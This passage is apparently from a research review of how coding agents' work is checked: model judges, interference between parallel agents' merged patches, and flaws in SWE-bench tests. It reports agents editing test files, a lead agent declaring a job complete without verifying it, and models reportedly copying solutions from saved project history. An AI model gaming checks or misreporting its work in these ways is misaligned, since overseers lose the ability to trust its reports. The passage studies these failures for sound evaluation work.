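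However, the rubrics can be too strict. The human-written fixes that the projects had adopted scored only 0.82 on average. Raghavendra and colleagues found that criteria about where and how much to edit were sometimes more prescriptive than the accepted fix. Such a rubric would reject correct work if it were used to decide whether an agent has finished.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Apart from the scores for the human fixes and the small set of code questions, the accuracy figures above treat the tests as the correct answer, so any fault that only the judge detects counts as the judge's mistake. The figures are therefore weaker support for the main argument, that a model can detect problems that tests miss. Suppose 100 patches pass the hidden tests, but 10 have a fault that the tests do not cover. A judge that rejects exactly those 10 scores 90% on this group, while one that accepts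 all 100 scores 100%.

Training on test results can add to this problem. Shum and colleagues criticise the tests in real projects, but they use test results both to train their judge and to score it. Zeng and colleagues had a stronger model produce example judgments for training and kept only those whose verdict matched the test results, so they discarded any example in which that model correctly rejected a patch that had passed weak tests.

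These results still support the narrower claim that a model can often predict test results when nobody can run the tests. That would be useful for a project without a working test environment. But researchers can only measure the accuracy of these predictions on projects that have tests, and these may be better organised and documented than the legacy code the argument is about.

Two of the judges also had information that a stopping check normally lacks. Ugare and Chandra gave theirs the code of the new tests, and also the correct fix when it judged the 200 patches. Zeng and colleagues gave theirs the correct fix. SWE-RM and the rubric method need neither the new tests nor the fix, so their results are closer to the shop's situation, although the researchers mainly tested them by having them choose among many attempts. Most of these studies used judges released in 2025, and newer models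 may trace code more accurately.

### Evidence that does not rely on tests

Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. One fixed a crash in Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, that occurred when a user saved a figure with a small inset chart and asked for tight margins. The agent's patch returned a box of zero size whenever the information needed to draw the inset was missing. This stopped the crash, and the hidden tests passed. But Matplotlib then ignored the inset when it calculated the layout, so the saved figure no longer placed it correctly. The rubric exposed the fault because it required the inset to keep its position and size.

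This case is clear on its own, because anyone can follow how the empty box affects the layout. The same rubric also shows the method's weakness. It required the agent to set a particular attribute before a particular call, so a correct patch that solved the problem another way would have lost points.

To estimate how often the complaints were useful, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 classify rubric judgments from 100 tasks. For patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, it labeled 54% of the failed criteria as pointing to a substantive problem, most often an unfixed root cause or a missed edge case, and 46% as low in value, for example because they were too specific or redundant. GPT-5 had also done the original grading, so it was reviewing its own verdicts. It could compare them against the reference fix and the hidden tests, but its labels are weaker evidence than a review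 by the projects' developers would be.

*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair security flaws, compared the verdicts of its test programs with those of panels of model judges. Its developers examined the disagreements by hand and found that some tests had accepted incomplete repairs, while others had rejected valid ones because they wrongly assumed the structure of the reference fix. They added tests for the first fault and replaced the checks responsible for the second. They also found errors by the judges and corrected the instructions that had caused them. The judges could build the project and run the test program, so running the code may have helped them as much as reading it. The developers still use only the test programs to calculate the benchmark's scores.

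Wang and colleagues measured success by what later happened to the code, instead of by tests. They divided about 38,000 conversations between users and coding agents on the OpenHands platform into segments that begin with a user's request and end when the agent says it has finished. They recorded whether the project merged the resulting pull request, and what share of the lines written in a segment survived in the final merged version.

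Wang and colleagues trained small judges, with four billion parameters, to predict outcomes such as merging and code survival from the record of a segment. Judges trained only on benchmark runs, using test results as labels, did no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.48 for merging and 0.45 for code survival. The best judge trained on real sessions reached 0.69. The researchers conclude that passing benchmark tests is a poor guide to real outcomes. The results are consistent with that, but the benchmark-trained judges may simply have been poor judges, because they also did badly at choosing among attempts on SWE-bench itself, where 45.6% of their picks passed, compared with 57.9% of random picks.

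Training a judge on real outcomes did not reliably make it good at predicting test results either. Zeng and colleagues evaluated the judge that the OpenHands project released and measured AUCs of 0.49 and 0.52 against test results on their two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues had measured an AUC of 0.62 for their best judge of code survival on a different set of SWE-bench runs.

The best result on real sessions is also too weak for a stopping check. Judges that accepted nearly every segment were right about 54% of the time on code survival, so roughly that share of segments succeeded. The best judge accepted 87% of the successful segments, and 60% of the segments it accepted had succeeded. By the earlier formula, with p = 0.54 and a = 0.87, it also accepted about two-thirds of the unsuccessful segments.

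Surviving code can still contain bugs, and a user may remove good code after a change of plan, so Wang and colleagues do not treat survival as proof of correctness. Their data also rarely include how a session turned out. Only 4% of the segments had a code-survival label and 6% had a merge label.

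## Failures that appear only when the parts are combined

The judges described so far, and the tests that scored them, dealt with one agent's patch at a time. A lead agent that has divided a job must merge several patches, and the merged result can fail even when each patch passes its own unit checks. Two short calculations show how this happens, using illustrative numbers that do not come from any study.

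Suppose ten agents each write one part, and each part is right 95% of the time. If errors in different parts are independent, all ten are right with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. If better unit checks raise each part to 99%, that probability rises to about 90%.

Parts can also interfere with each other, causing a failure when combined that none of them causes alone. Ten parts form 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2), and if each pair has a 1% chance of interference, about 64% of merged results are free of it (0.99^45). Unit checks cannot raise that figure, because each one runs with only one of the new parts present. If each part also has a 99% chance of being right on its own, only about 58% of merged results would work. The number of pairs grows faster than the number of parts. Twenty parts form 190 pairs, which would leave only about 15% of merged results free of interference.

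Real parts vary more than this. Two parts that share no code or data can hardly interfere, while one change to a widely used function can break many parts at once. The result also depends heavily on the assumed 1%.

### A merge that leaves a price out of date

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives a small example in which a service keeps its prices in a database and two agents start from the same version of its code.

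Agent A speeds up price lookups by adding a cache, which holds recently read prices in memory. `get_price` now looks in the cache first. If the price is missing, it copies the price from the database into the cache and returns the cached copy. Agent A also edits `update_price`, which changes a single price, so that it writes the new price to the database and deletes the old copy from the cache. The next lookup then has to fetch the new price.

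Agent B adds `bulk_update`, which changes many prices at once by writing them to the database. Agent B's copy of the code has no cache, so there is nothing to clear.

The version control tool Git merges the two changes without a conflict. Suppose product x costs 100 and the owner then uses the bulk update to cut its price to 80.

| Step | Price in database | Price in cache | Price returned |
|---|---|---|---|
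| Start | 100 | none | |
| Look up x | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bulk update sets x to 80 | 80 | 100 | |
| Look up x again | 80 | 100 | 100 |

The last lookup should return 80, but `get_price` finds x in the cache and never reads the database. Each agent's code works without the other's. Agent A introduced a rule that every price change must clear the cached price, and agent B wrote a price change that breaks it because B's copy of the code did not contain that rule.

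Rerunning both agents' unit tests on the merged code might not reveal the fault. Agent A's tests would probably change a price through `update_price`, which still works. Agent B's tests would probably call `bulk_update` and then look up the price, which also works if nothing has looked it up before. A test catches the fault only if it looks up the price, runs the bulk update and looks it up again. Agent B had no reason to include the first lookup, since it makes no difference in code without a cache.

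### Measuring interference

Xia and colleagues built a benchmark called STALE to measure such failures. In its main condition, two agents start from the same commit and never see each other's changes. The benchmark then merges their patches and runs the same tests on the code with the first patch alone, the second patch alone, and both together. It counts the tests that fail only on the merged version, and the pair shows interference if there is at least one. A pair is eligible only if each patch passes the tests for its own task.

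The rule about using one set of tests came from a mistake. At first, Xia and colleagues ran only a patch's own tests on that patch, but ran both sets on the merged code. Suppose the shop's server agent breaks a test that belongs to the button agent's task. Nobody runs that test on the server patch alone, so the failure first appears after merging and looks like interference, although the server patch caused it by itself. Some agents had also edited test files, which could keep the hidden tests from applying consistently. After the researchers discarded those edits and ran the combined tests on every version, nearly all the apparent interference disappeared. Interference and a single faulty patch both break the merged code, but a patch that fails by itself can be repaired without knowing anything about the other.

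In STALE's synthetic tasks, the researchers added four small helper functions to a copy of Django and asked an agent to write code that calls them. While the agent worked, a script renamed some helpers, gave them a new required argument or changed what they return. When the script renamed helpers or added arguments, the blind agent, which was not told of the changes, wrote code that failed on every changed helper. A message of about 130 tokens describing the change reduced the average interference count from 2.50 failing tests to 0.04.

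The second group has 417 pairs of real pull requests that Django's developers had merged. Both pull requests in each pair edited at least one of the same files. Agents using a GPT-5-class model attempted every pair in two harnesses, for 834 runs. One run showed interference, with a single failing test.

For the third group, the researchers made scripted changes to 12 of Django's helpers. One of these, `phone2numeric`, turns the letters in a phone number into digits. GPT-5.5 had to write a function that strips spaces and hyphens from a number and calls this helper, while the script renamed the helper to `phone_to_numeric`. The new function passed its tests alone and merged cleanly, then crashed because it still called the old name. Failures of this kind occurred in 105 of 108 runs. When the agent received a message describing the other change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded. In some of the failed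 runs, the agent edited the helper itself and caused a merge conflict.

Neither the 97% nor the one case in 834 shows how often interference happens in practice. In the constructed tasks, a script breaks a helper and the instructions tell an agent to use that helper, so the design nearly guarantees a collision. The 97% shows that an agent working from old code does not protect itself against a change it cannot see. The Django pull requests have the opposite bias, because developers had reviewed them and may already have made them compatible, and because the researchers had dropped every pair whose human-written patches conflicted.

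The definition may also miss some interference between new features. A test counts only if it passes with each patch alone, and a test of `bulk_update` cannot pass on the version that has only the cache, because that function does not exist there. Taken literally, the definition excludes the out-of-date price that Xia and colleagues use to introduce the problem. For the pairs of Django pull requests, it would mainly detect damage to features that existed before either patch, so the one case in 834 is better read as a minimum. The constructed tasks avoid this problem because a run counted there if the new function passed alone and failed after the scripted change.

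### Two agents against one

Unlike STALE's blind agents, those in *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) can exchange messages while they work. The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task consists of two features that can coexist but often require changes to the same code. Either two agents build one feature each in separate copies of the project, or a single agent builds both. The benchmark then runs the tests for both features on the final code.

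Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. In a smaller experiment with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some drop is expected because each extra agent presumably adds a feature that also has to work. If every feature had the same independent chance of success, the two-agent rate would imply about 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The steeper observed drop is consistent with a penalty that grows with the number of pairs of agents, though 46 tasks are too few to establish that.

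Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts for most of the models but did not significantly improve success. In one case, two agents avoided a conflict by agreeing on which lines each would edit, but they never discussed the parameter values their code should use, and the merged result failed. A clean merge may therefore show only that the agents edited different lines.

All the models in CooperBench date from 2025, but a newer one, Claude Opus 4.6, still had difficulty. In *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a single agent solved 26 of the 47 benchmark pairs tested, and two agents using the benchmark's standard set-up solved 13. Two agents solved 28 with the researchers' own system, which turns recurring problems between agents into rules that the harness enforces. The researchers also excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 pairs as broken, so the original success rates may be too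 low both for single agents and for two agents working together.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests Claude Opus 4.8 on ParallACT, a benchmark that gives each agent a request that could have come from a different developer. In "contradictory" tasks, both requests require changes to the same code, and simply joining two separate solutions fails. In "complementary" tasks, the two solutions have to agree on a shared interface, such as a function's name and the data it returns. The table shows how often the final code satisfied both requests, on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks.

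| Who does the work | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| A lead that gives each request to a subagent | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |

Mediratta and colleagues tried three ways of combining parallel agents' patches, including a model that resolves conflicts, and counted a task as solved if any of the three results passed. A single poor merging tool therefore does not explain the low figures in the last row.

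The lead agent is the closest match to the shop, because it has the whole goal before it divides the work. With Opus 4.8 it did almost as well as a single agent, and there were so few tasks that the difference could be chance. Across six combinations of harness and open-weight model, the lead averaged 46% on contradictory tasks, compared with 60% for a single agent, and 59% on complementary tasks, compared with 72% for a single agent. For those models at least, splitting the job lowered scores even when one agent had access to all of it.

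In another condition, the researchers gave the agents the hidden tests to debug against. A single agent with both requests and all the tests solved 98% of contradictory tasks. Two parallel agents, each with the tests for its own request, solved 38% once their work was merged.

In 58% of the parallel agents' failures on contradictory tasks, each patch passed its own tests but no combination of the two passed the joint tests. Git reported a merge conflict in 98% of those cases, so a harness would have detected a problem before running any code. In 53% of the failures on complementary tasks, the patches merged cleanly but were inconsistent in a name, a function's arguments or the shape of the data. Finding these mismatches required running the merged code or reading both patches closely.

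Like STALE's constructed tasks, both benchmarks consist of work chosen because it was likely to conflict. Mediratta and colleagues say that their results do not predict how often such conflicts arise. But they also say that STALE found interference in most tasks, which is true of its constructed tasks but not of its Django pull requests.

### A program that builds but lacks its commands

Coding agents now often decide for themselves when to start subagents. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) and Kimi Code (Kimi K3) with this feature on and off, using 354 coding tasks for a total of 2,124 runs.

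The benefit of subagents depended on task size. On SWE-bench Verified, where most fixes are small, Claude Code solved 83% of tasks without subagents and 59% with them, while Codex solved 71% either way. On LoopsBench, which had the largest tasks, Claude Code went from 7.1% without subagents to 21.4% with them, although that is a change from two tasks to six. Subagents multiplied token use by 1.41 to 3.31, depending on the product.

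In one run, Kimi Code left no time to assemble the parts of its program. It had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences, from the tool's documentation and a working copy. The main agent wrote the shared code and the build script. At 17.5 minutes into the run, it divided 22 commands among 20 subagents and waited for the whole batch to finish. It had assumed a time limit of two hours for each subagent, although the entire task had less than 23 minutes left.

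Two subagents reported that they had finished. The harness stopped the other 18 at the deadline, though five of them had already written source files. The main agent never got to the integration and final tests it had planned. The program it left behind builds but passes only 92 of 440 tests. The subagent responsible for `seq`, one of the main commands, had written no code for it, so the program returns an "unrecognized command" error for `seq`.

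This failure is simpler than interference, since a part is missing. It still shows that time must be set aside for an acceptance check. Running each command once would have revealed the missing part, and a main agent that collected results as they arrived might have had time to add it.

The researchers also read all 1,062 runs with subagents and found 804 coordination problems in 650 of them. A third of the problems involved shared files and merging, mostly agents overwriting each other's work. In 18 cases the main agent declared the job complete without fully checking the combined result, and in 7 someone changed the product after it had been verified. Only 5 cases involved related parts built without an agreed interface, possibly because the main agent in these products writes the instructions for every subagent and can describe the interface in advance. The count is based on reading runs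 and test results, so it could easily miss interference that no test exposed.

In one of the five, a subagent wrote a function that returned a file's permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755". The first run of all the parts together produced nine failures, and the main agent had to reconcile the function with the tests. The integration run was useful because it happened early enough for someone to act on the failures.

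Subagents can also interfere with each other's checks. In another run, two of them kept their test data in the same temporary folder. One replaced the folder's contents with its own files, and the other continued testing with the wrong data. A unit check that runs while other agents are working may therefore pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the part it examines. Rerunning it in a clean checkout, with no other agents working, removes that problem.

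### New work that breaks old work

A new change can also break something that has worked for weeks. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes this happening repeatedly in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. Each agent worked in its own copy of the code, merged the others' changes, and then sent its work to a shared repository.

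Near the end of the project, the agents frequently broke existing functions when they added new ones. Carlini responded by running the tests automatically whenever an agent submitted a change (continuous integration) and by setting stricter rules to keep harmful changes out. This helped the agents test their own work, but new features and fixes still broke working code when Carlini tried to remove the compiler's last limitations. Opus 4.6 appeared to be near the limit of what it could manage in a project of that size. Carlini did not run a single agent for comparison, so the account doesn't show how much of the breakage came from working in parallel.

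The project also shows how hard it can be to find a fault that appears only when two parts are combined. The compiler passed 99% of its test suites before the agents tried it on the Linux kernel, where they got stuck because all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, to build most of the kernel's files and the new compiler to build the rest. If the kernel failed, the fault lay in the files the new compiler had built, and the agents could narrow it down by building more of them with GCC.

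That method tests each new part among parts that are known to work, so it cannot reveal a fault that needs two new parts. Certain pairs of kernel files failed when the new compiler built both, though each file worked when GCC built the rest of the kernel, so a further search had to look for such pairs. The shop faces the same difficulty when it combines patches from different agents.

For ten parts, one test run on the merged result checks all 45 pairs, to the extent that the tests cover them. A failure shows only that something is broken, so the harness still has to find out which parts are involved. One approach that takes little compute is to merge the parts one at a time and rerun the tests after each merge. The first failure then points to the newest part in combination with something already merged. For the shop, this takes three runs.

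### What a run of the merged result can catch

Some combinations fail when the program is built. Others fail only when a check runs the two parts together along the path where they disagree. Renaming `phone2numeric` causes the second kind of failure, because Python looks up a function's name only when it runs the line that calls it.

Rerunning the agents' unit checks after merging catches a mismatch between parts only if those checks use the real neighbouring part. If a test of the shop's button uses a stand-in for the server, it will still pass on the merged shop no matter what has changed in the real server, so an integration test is needed to find the mismatch.

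Checking that the parts connect is not enough to catch wrong values. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026) describes a test in which one agent renames an invoice field and changes its unit from dollars to whole cents, while another writes code that adds up invoices in the old format. The changes merged cleanly, but the combined code failed its acceptance check in all 15 runs with Opus 4.8. It failed just as often when the second agent received only a vague warning that a teammate might be editing something. When the second agent was told the exact change and the merge order, all 15 runs passed. The study has one author, and this is one scenario, designed so that the second agent could not guess the new format. It shows why a check needs an expected total, because a test that only confirms that the code returns a number could pass with a wrong amount.

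An end-to-end run covers the steps between the parts that nobody thought to test. The seqtk tests resemble one because they run the finished program from the command line, as a user would. In the shop, a person might look at a product, apply a sale to the whole catalogue and look at the product again. This would expose the out-of-date price even if nobody knew about the cache. A script that applies the sale before opening the page would miss it.

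It is unclear how much an end-to-end run would add to a good set of tests. STALE, CooperBench and ParallACT all use tests to decide whether merged code works, so their results count code as a success even if it fails in a way that only a user would encounter.

### Asking a model about merged work

None of these studies reports how accurately a model judge can tell whether merged work is finished. In ParallACT, one model resolved merge conflicts and another labeled the agents' messages. In CooperBench, GPT-5 sorted failures into types. The studies used tests to judge the code, and the model judges discussed earlier assessed single patches.

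A judge could catch the out-of-date price without running any code. If it saw `update_price` and `bulk_update` side by side, it might notice that only one of them clears the cache, even though none of the tests looks up a price twice. In a large project, though, the two functions may be in different files, among thousands of changed lines, and the judge would have to connect them without knowing that they matter. STALE's message helped in 89 of 108 runs partly because its author already knew which change to describe. A judge that reads each patch separately could not connect the two functions, and a judge that reads the transcript might see only what the subagents told the lead.

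STALE's constructed tasks could be used for a reasonable first experiment. A researcher could give a judge the merged code from the runs that failed, without the test results, along with a similar number of working merges, because otherwise a judge that rejected everything would get a perfect score. The researcher could also compare a judge that only reads the code with one that can run it, since the second might find the failure by executing the code.

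### How common interference is

To learn how often interference occurs, researchers need records of the code that parallel agents wrote, saved before anyone reviewed or repaired it. Xia and colleagues ask for the common starting commit, the patch that each agent wrote independently, and the intermediate states. Companies that run teams of agents probably produce such records every day, but they would have to save each subagent's patch before the lead agent changes it, because the lead can also break working modules while combining them.

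The sample should include every job that an agent divided, even if the parts are mostly unrelated. Selecting only pairs that edit the same file would miss interference between different files, and it would overstate the rate of these failures if most divided jobs have separate parts. Researchers would run the same tests on each patch alone and on the combined patches, and count merge conflicts and overwritten files separately. Because tests miss some interference, researchers would also need to follow the code for some time and trace later bugs to the changes that caused them. Jobs with more than two parts need their own analysis because some failures may require three or more changes at once, as Xia and colleagues note.

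If each pair of parts had a 1 in 834 chance of interfering, the same as the share of runs that showed interference on the Django pull requests, a job with ten parts would have no interference about 95% of the time. At the 1% chance assumed earlier, that figure would be 64%. Testing a random sample of about a thousand pairs would be enough to tell the two rates apart, provided that the tests could detect the failures.

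## What passing human-written tests proves

Most of the figures so far count code as correct if it passes a benchmark's tests. In SWE-bench, those tests come from the developers who fixed the original bug, usually in the same pull request as the fix. Passing them is much stronger evidence than an agent's own report that it succeeded, but the tests can accept faulty code and reject correct code.

### Plausible and correct patches

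Researchers faced this problem before coding agents existed, in automated program repair, the study of tools that fix bugs without a programmer. They call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, and correct if the patched software does what it is supposed to do. A test suite covers only some of the inputs a program will receive, so a plausible patch may still be incorrect.

Early repair tools tried many small edits and kept one that passed the tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) summarises later audits of such tools. One team concluded that most plausible (test-passing) patches deleted the functionality in question, which can stop a test from failing without fixing anything. Another team examined 84 plausible patches for real bugs in Java programs and judged 11 correct.

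Wu and colleagues describe a study of two repair tools in which patches that passed the tests but were wrong outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Giving the tools more edits to choose from could lead to fewer correct repairs, because a tool that stops at an early passing patch may reach a wrong one first.

An agent working against a stopping check learns from failing it, so it has more chance to fit its code to the check than an agent on SWE-bench, which never sees the hidden tests. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment that gave a repair system the benchmark's own test for each bug. Some of the system's patches passed that test but failed other tests that the researchers withheld.

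### Tests that tell two patches apart

Wang, Pradel and Liu wanted to know how many passing patches on SWE-bench Verified are wrong. They collected all 877 passing patches from three agent systems that had each attempted the benchmark's 500 tasks.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in the original pull request, so a patch can pass even if it breaks something that another test file covers. The researchers first ran each project's whole existing test suite and found that 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' own fix passes, not counting unreliable tests and tests of formatting rules. One of the 68 changed how Django encodes session data in an older format, and it failed a test of the function that decodes that format. The acceptance gate described earlier, which runs the whole existing suite, would have caught all 68.

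The researchers built PatchDiff to find faults that the existing tests miss. It compares two versions of the project, one with the agent's patch and one with the reference patch, which is the fix the developers adopted. It skips the pair if the patches are identical apart from comments. Otherwise it runs the existing tests on both versions and records the chain of functions from each test to the edited code. The first function in each chain that is not part of a test becomes a target, because developers usually have definite expectations of a function they test directly. PatchDiff keeps at most ten targets, choosing those closest to the edited code.

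For each target, a language model (GPT-4o mini) receives both patches, the relevant code and an example chain from each version. It reasons about how the patches differ, then writes ten test files, each meant to pass on one version and fail on the other. If a file does not separate the versions and some of its tests fail on both, the model gets two rounds to repair it. PatchDiff discards tests that reach the edited code some other way. It then runs each remaining test 20 times on each version and keeps only those that pass every time on one version and fail at least once on the other.

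One such test concerned SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. When a user switched off automatic evaluation and created a point with coordinates 1 and 2, SymPy wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates, which are not permitted. With evaluation off, the function that extracts a number's imaginary part always returned a value that Python treats as true, even for real numbers. The reference patch checks whether the imaginary part is nonzero. The agent's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off. Both patches remove the false error, so both passed the benchmark. PatchDiff's test tried to create a point with an imaginary coordinate while evaluation was off. The reference version raised the error, but the agent's version accepted the invalid point.

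PatchDiff found at least one separating test for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Of those 260, 215 had passed the whole developer suite.

The tool needs a reference patch, so it could not serve as a stopping check for the shop's download button, which has no reference patch because nobody has built it before. The tool is useful for measuring how much an existing set of tests misses.

### Why a difference is not proof of error

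A separating test shows that two versions behave differently on some input, but not which version is right or whether the request specifies the right behavior. The reference patch may include a choice that nobody asked for, or the test may use an input for which the program's behavior is unspecified.

Wang, Pradel and Liu therefore inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand, using the issue, the project's code and the test results. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. In two of the correct cases, the difference came from a change in the reference patch that was unrelated to the issue. In the other two, the test used an invalid input.

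They could not decide the remaining 51 because the issues did not contain enough detail. One came from a report that Matplotlib crashed when a user saved a figure object to reload it later. The agent's patch saves the figure without its canvas, the component that displays it, and leaves the canvas empty after reloading. The reference patch makes the canvas available again. Stopping the crash was the only request in the report, so either behaviour might be acceptable.

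Human labels can be wrong too. Wu and colleagues describe an older study of Java programs that ran generated tests on 257 patches people had labeled correct. The tests found 16 differences from the reference. On further inspection, ten of the labels were mistaken and six of the differences were false alarms.

If the 77 patches are representative, about 74 of the 260 are incorrect. Another 23 patches failed the developer suite without PatchDiff flagging them, for a total of about 97, or 11% of the 877. If every undecided patch were also incorrect, the share would be about 31%. Both figures leave out faults that neither method found.

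Between 69% and 89% of the accepted patches were then correct. The three systems made 1,500 attempts, and 623 failed the benchmark's tests. If all 623 were wrong and, on the lower estimate, the tests accepted another 97 wrong patches, they accepted 97 of 720 wrong patches, so b in the earlier formula was about 0.13. If the tests also rejected some correct patches, there were fewer wrong patches in total and b was higher.

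Most of the incorrect patches solved the reported problem but did harm elsewhere. Of the 22, 11 broke existing behaviour through the fix itself, as in the SymPy case, and 3 included an unnecessary change that altered something else. Only 6 were partial fixes, and the other 2 contained plain coding errors. Across all 77 patches, the difference came from something the agent had added in 21 cases and from something it had left out in 4. Testing only the requested feature is therefore a poor guard against the most common kind of fault in this sample.

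### Errors in the scoring software

A test can also give the right result while the software that collects it records the wrong one. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found this problem in SWE-bench, where a short program specific to each project extracts test results from the printed log. Some Django tests print their name on one line and a description on the next, followed by "ok". The program recorded the description as the name, so one task's list of required tests included an entry called "Regression for #9362". A patch could then break the real test without the scorer detecting it.

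Such errors affected the test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. When Yu and colleagues corrected the program and the lists, 79 patches that the benchmark had counted as passing turned out to fail.

They also looked for weak tests. Their tool has a model write extra tests from the issue and the developers' tests, runs them on both the agent's patch and the reference, and flags any case where the results differ. Two of the researchers examined each flagged case. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests were insufficient, even though OpenAI had hired 93 developers to check the benchmark before its release. The extra tests rejected 92 of 584 patches that had passed those tasks.

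Their opening example of a weak test comes from seaborn, a Python charting library, where the task was to fit a curve to data with missing values. The developers' test used data with values missing from both the x and y lists. An agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. The patch passed the developers' test but failed when only x had missing values.

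Together, the two corrections turned 169 passes into failures and changed the rank of 11 of the 45 agents on the leaderboard. The effect on any one agent was modest, and the leader lost 7 of its 275 passes, or 2.5%. This is well below PatchDiff's 11% estimate, partly because this method could only improve tests where it found a convincing counterexample, which it did in 26 tasks.

A team that builds its own acceptance gate can make the same mistake, for example by searching the log for the word "passed". Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the name and outcome of every test along with the log, so that the team can tell a skipped test or a misread line from a real pass.

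### A flush in the wrong place

Even a test that runs properly and targets the requested feature can pass for the wrong reason. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces an example of this in a Django issue about flushing. Programs often hold printed text in memory before displaying it, and a flush sends that text immediately. Django's command-line tools print through a wrapper around the real output, but calling `flush` on the wrapper had no effect on the real output. The task was to fix that.

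The developers' test prints "Working...", calls `flush`, prints "OK", and then checks that the real output was flushed at some point. It doesn't check which line caused the flush.

Two small open-weight models, Devstral and Qwen, each attempted the repair under two sets of instructions. Both Devstral patches made the wrapper's `flush` pass the call on to the real output, as the official fix does. Both Qwen patches made the same edit, adding a flush to the function that prints text and leaving the wrapper's own `flush` unchanged. This edit passed the test because printing "Working..." and "OK" each triggered a flush.

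| Version | Developers' test | Flushes caused by the explicit `flush` call | Printing to an output that has no `flush` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | fails | 0 | works |
| Official fix | passes | 1 | works |
| Devstral patches | passes | 1 | works |
| Qwen patch | passes | 0 | crashes |

The Qwen patch makes text appear as soon as a command prints it, which is arguably what users wanted. But the explicit call still does nothing. The patch also breaks outputs that accept text but have no `flush` function, which now crash on the first print.

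This test fails on the old code, as the acceptance gate requires of a new test, and passes on the official fix. The Qwen and Devstral patches pass it too, so no rule based only on this test's pass or fail result can tell them apart. Gao separated them by clearing the record of flushes after the first print and then calling `flush`. The official fix and the Devstral patches still registered a flush, but the Qwen patch did not.

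Another experiment showed that the test is only loosely tied to the feature. When Gao deleted the explicit `flush` call from the test, the official fix still passed, probably because Python flushes the wrapper when it discards it at the end. When Gao's code kept the wrapper in memory, the shortened test failed.

This is one issue and one distinct faulty patch, and the study does not estimate how often such cases occur. The general remedy is to have a test check the result immediately before and after the action it tests. For the shop, a test that looks for a spreadsheet in the downloads folder should first confirm that the folder is empty, because an earlier test may have left one there.

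### Tests that reject correct work

Developers who write a test alongside their fix can also build details of that fix into the test. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. In 59.4% of the tasks, they found faults in the tests or the description that made the task extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for a very capable person or model.

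In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. One task, from the code-checking tool Pylint, was to show Python's type annotations in the diagrams the tool draws. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the developers wrote for their own solution and that the task never mentions. A solution that draws the right diagrams but gives its function another name fails before any test runs.

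In another 18.8%, the tests covered functionality that the description left out. One SymPy pull request fixed three problems in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the problem described and failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI picked these tasks because a model kept failing them, so 59.4% is not an estimate of the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. But at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) are flawed. Three experts had already reviewed each task in 2024 to remove such flaws, so these flaws seem hard to spot by reading a test and easier to find once a capable solver keeps failing it.

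OpenAI's audit also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. A model can pass an overly strict test by recalling the original fix, and such a pass is weak evidence of how it would do on a new request.

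OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review by five software engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

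A tiny difference can decide whether an answer passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, one task description called for a single space where the hidden test expected two.

Some of the broken tasks let incomplete fixes pass because their tests cover too little. The engineers named low test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent-based review put the share at 4.1%. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, they must be passing some of the broken ones. Weak tests probably explain part of this, and cheating may explain another part, since The Decoder reports that some models had copied solutions from the project's saved history.

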